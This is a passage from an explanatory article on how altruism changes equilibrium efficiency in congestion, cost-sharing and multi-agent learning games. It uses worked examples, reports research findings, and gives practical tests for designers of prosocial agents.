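| Linear congestion | (5 + 4a)/(2 + a) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Cost sharing, ten agents | 10/(1 − a) | 10 | 20 | no limit |
| Valid utility | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One resource each, same choices for all | 4/(3 + a) | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |

In a linear congestion game, agents choose roads or other resources, and the delay on each one rises in a straight line with the number of users. As the level of altruism, a, rises from 0 to 1, the worst-case total delay at equilibrium rises from 2.5 to 3 times the optimum. But total delay in the best equilibrium is at most 2/(1 + a) times the optimum, a limit that falls from 2 to 1. Chen and colleagues suggest that both trends arise because altruists turn down some moves that would help themselves but hurt others, so more joint choices are stable, including some very good and some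 very bad ones.

In a cost-sharing game, everyone who uses a facility pays an equal share of its fixed cost. Suppose ten agents all use a facility that costs 20 when an equally good one costs 1. An agent that switches alone pays 1 instead of 2, but the other nine then pay 2 more between them. At a = 0.5, their loss counts as 1 and cancels the agent's own gain, so it has no reason to switch, and the group pays 20 times what it needs to. Selfish agents would all switch. With n agents, the group can pay up to n/(1 − a) times the optimum. As altruism increases, the best equilibrium again improves, and for ten agents the limit on its cost falls from 2.93 times the optimum to the optimum itself.

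In a valid utility game, the agents' choices together produce a benefit with diminishing returns, and each agent receives at least as much as it adds to that benefit. For example, suppose agent 1 can cover either of two sites, while agent 2 can cover only the first site or stay at home. If agent 1 covers the first site, agent 2 can't add anything. Agent 1 could move to the second site so that agent 2 could cover the first, but its move alone wouldn't change the total benefit, so even an altruist has no reason to make it. The agents then cover one site instead of two, whatever their level of altruism.

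*Bounding the Inefficiency of Altruism Through Social Contribution Games* (Rahn and Schäfer, 2013) explains why altruism affects some games and not others. Suppose each agent bears exactly the loss that its presence adds to the total, which is a difference reward with "stay away" as the default action. The agent's choice then has no effect on everyone else's combined loss, so caring about them can't change what it does. Drivers in traffic bear their own delay but not the delay they cause others, so altruism does change what they do. If drivers care about some people and not others, the guarantee for linear congestion games weakens to 17/3 (about 5.67).

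The last row of the table covers cases such as jobs that each choose one server from the same list. Altruism helps in these cases, and fully altruistic agents reach the optimum in every equilibrium where no agent randomises. The improvement disappears if they randomise. When ten jobs each pick one of ten identical servers at random, the expected total delay is 19, compared with 10 when each job has its own server, and choosing this way is an equilibrium at every level of altruism.

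### A move that an altruist refuses

Two drivers each live next to a different bridge. Crossing a bridge takes 2 minutes with one car on it and 4 minutes with two. Either driver can use the other's bridge instead, after a 3-minute detour. The table gives their travel times, so lower is better.

| | Driver 2: near bridge | Driver 2: far bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1: near bridge | (2, 2) | (4, 7) |
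| Driver 1: far bridge | (7, 4) | (5, 5) |

Suppose each driver uses the bridge farther from them, for a total of 10 minutes. If driver 1 switches to the nearer bridge, driver 1 saves one minute, but driver 2, who is already using that bridge, loses two. A selfish driver 1 would switch anyway, and driver 2 could then save 5 minutes by switching too, which would bring the total down to 4. A fully altruistic driver 1 would not switch, because switching alone would raise the total from 10 to 11, and a fully altruistic driver 2 would not switch for the same reason.

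Selfish drivers have only one equilibrium in this game, and it is the best outcome. The bad equilibrium appears once *a* reaches 0.5, when the two minutes driver 2 loses matter as much to driver 1 as the minute driver 1 saves. A shared reward created the same kind of bad equilibrium in the modified field.

The drivers could reach a better outcome by switching routes together. *Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2024) argues that a large part of the inefficiency comes from agents deciding one at a time. In linear congestion games, even the best objective a designer could give to separate drivers guarantees only that total travel time is at most about 2.012 times the optimum. If groups of up to k altruists can move together whenever this lowers the total, the optimum is still an equilibrium, and the worst case improves as k grows.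 A designer who wants altruistic agents should therefore also give them a way to coordinate their moves.

### Altruistic and selfish drivers on the same roads

When traffic has so many drivers that each has a negligible effect, full altruism by all of them minimises total delay on any network. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, asked what happens if only some drivers are altruistic, as when a fleet of self-driving cars shares the roads with commuters. The perversity index is the total delay of the mixed traffic divided by the total delay if everyone were selfish.

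A slightly changed example from *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) shows how the index rises above 1. Three roads lead to a city. Road A always takes 19 minutes, road C always takes 10, and road B takes 1 minute for every hundred cars on it. Half of the 2,000 drivers can't use road C. If everyone is selfish, those drivers take B, the others take C, and every trip lasts 10 minutes.

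Now suppose the drivers who can't use C become altruistic:

1. A car on B spends 10 minutes on the road and delays the other cars by 10 minutes in total. An altruist counts this as 20, so it prefers A, at 19.
2. As the altruists leave, B gets faster, and selfish drivers come over from C until B takes 10 minutes again.
3. The altruists now take 19 minutes, the selfish drivers still take 10, and C is empty.

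The average trip has risen from 10 minutes to 14.5, and nobody is better off.

Brown proves that with linear delays the index is at most 1 plus the smaller group's share of the traffic. The potential harm is therefore greatest with an even split, when the index can reach 1.5. With 10% altruists, it can't exceed 1.1. Entirely selfish traffic on such roads produces at most 4/3 of the optimal total delay, so partial altruism can do more damage than selfishness. If delays grow with the fourth power of traffic, the index's upper limit for an even split is 3.

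These results apply to networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side. On such a network, Hill and Brown prove that extra altruists never increase the total delay if all drivers can use every route and no combination of roads is off limits. Both conditions matter. In another of their examples, all drivers have the same routes but can't combine two of the roads, and making half the traffic altruistic raises the total delay from 4 to 5. On more complicated networks, extra altruists can increase the total delay even when all drivers can use every route.

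### Exploitation

A selfish partner can also exploit a prosocial agent directly. In the field with γ at 0.5, suppose agent 1 weighs both agents' rewards equally and agent 2 cares only about its own. Agent 2 grabs, because grabbing is its best choice whatever agent 1 does. Agent 1 then values restraint at 2.5, half of its partner's 5, and grabbing at 2, so it restrains itself and receives 0 while agent 2 receives 5. Two selfish agents would have received 2 each, so agent 1's concern raises the total only from 4 to 5.

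Agent 1's concern is within the limit that Peysakhovich and Lerer advise, but that limit ensures only that any sacrifice agent 1 makes raises the total reward. Only one agent has changed its incentives here, whereas both did in the earlier sharing agreements.

An agent is open to this kind of exploitation once its self-interest share falls below 0.6, because restraint is then its best choice whatever its partner does. An owner who doesn't know the partner should therefore keep the share between 0.6 and 0.8, although two agents set this way may fail to trust each other.

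### Making cooperation conditional

Another response is to cooperate only as long as the partner does, as grim trigger and tit-for-tat do. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds that self-interested learners can also learn to cooperate if they value the future more than the immediate temptation to defect.

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sees only its own rewards. It estimates how a situation looks to its partner by swapping their roles in its own value estimates. The agent has a cooperative policy, which tries to raise both agents' estimated values, and a punishing policy, which tries to raise the agent's own and lower its partner's. It starts by cooperating and tracks the total shortfall between what it gets from the partner's actions and what it would expect from a cooperator.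 When the total passes a limit, the agent punishes the partner for a fixed number of steps, resets the total and cooperates again.

The table gives the two agents' total reward in repeated games where the partner was a standard selfish learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always used the cooperative policy averaged 0.7, while its partner averaged 3.7.

| Game | Highest possible | Two selfish learners | Selfish learner and constant cooperator | Selfish learner and switching agent |
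|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 4.4 | 5.99 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 4 | 6.7 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 20 | 14 | 13.4 | 16.8 |

In the traveler's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. Both receive the lower number, but the player who named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. The switching agent did best in all three games, even though it was still learning its own policies.

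The switching agent was less useful in CleanUp-Lite, a two-agent version of the river-cleaning game Clean Up. The average total was 14 for two selfish learners, 16 with the switching agent and 18 with the constant cooperator, but results varied a lot across the five runs. No single action counts as defection in this game. The switching agent punished its partner by zapping it, which also stopped the partner from cleaning.

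Morri and colleagues tested only pairs, where it is always clear who defected. In a larger group, a punishment may hit cooperators too. Punishment also works only if the partner responds to it, and not every agent does. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) finds that language models' choices depended more on their own previous move than on their partner's. Four models were still more likely to cooperate after their partner had cooperated, but Qwen was less likely to. In the field with γ at 0.5, the first grab ends the game, so a threat of later punishment cannot deter it.

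### Worst cases and typical systems

A price of anarchy of 3 means that no equilibrium in the class has a social cost more than 3 times the optimum. It can't be used to predict what a particular system will do. A bound that rises with altruism also doesn't mean that any given system gets worse as altruism increases, because the worst game at one level of altruism may differ from the worst game at another.

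Even when a bad equilibrium exists, agents may also rarely reach it. In the bridge example, a fully altruistic driver takes the near bridge if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 8 chance that the other driver will. Two altruists who start by choosing at random will therefore find the best outcome. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) shows that in standard worst-case examples for selfish agents, the bad equilibrium is unstable and common learning processes move away from it. These examples also require finely tuned traffic levels. According to *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017), the price of anarchy is usually close to 1 in both light and heavy traffic, though the paper also constructs a network where it stays high in both.

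The inefficiency measured on real roads is also lower than in the worst cases. Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017), in *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, tracked thousands of Singapore students on their way to school and compared their travel times with those of the fastest routes suggested by an online tool. The ratio of actual to suggested time was between 1.11 and 1.22 overall, about 1 for students on public transport, and between 1.40 and 1.94 for those who went by car. These are only rough estimates of the price of anarchy, because the tool finds a good route for one traveller rather than the best plan for the whole city.

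There is less evidence about altruistic agents in realistic traffic. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026) simulated traffic in Ingolstadt in which 40% of the vehicles were autonomous. When the autonomous vehicles chose routes selfishly, other vehicles' travel times rose by 1.7%. Adding a social term to their reward cut the increase to 1.1% and also left the autonomous vehicles better off. However, when the social term had a larger weight, the system fell short of the desired performance.

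A designer can look for these failures without knowing the optimum:

- **Compare levels of concern.** Run the system with selfish agents and with several degrees of sharing, from several starting points. If sharing lowers the total, the selfish version is the better baseline.
- **Change two agents at once.** After the agents settle, test changes to one policy at a time and then to pairs. If only the paired changes raise the total, the agents are stuck like the two drivers.
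- **Mix the population.** Test several proportions of prosocial and selfish agents, including an even split, and give them the same unequal access to resources that they will have in use.
- **Add a selfish learner.** Train it against the prosocial agent and record each agent's return as well as the total. In the field, the total would show an improvement from 4 to 5, while the prosocial agent's own return fell from 2 to 0.
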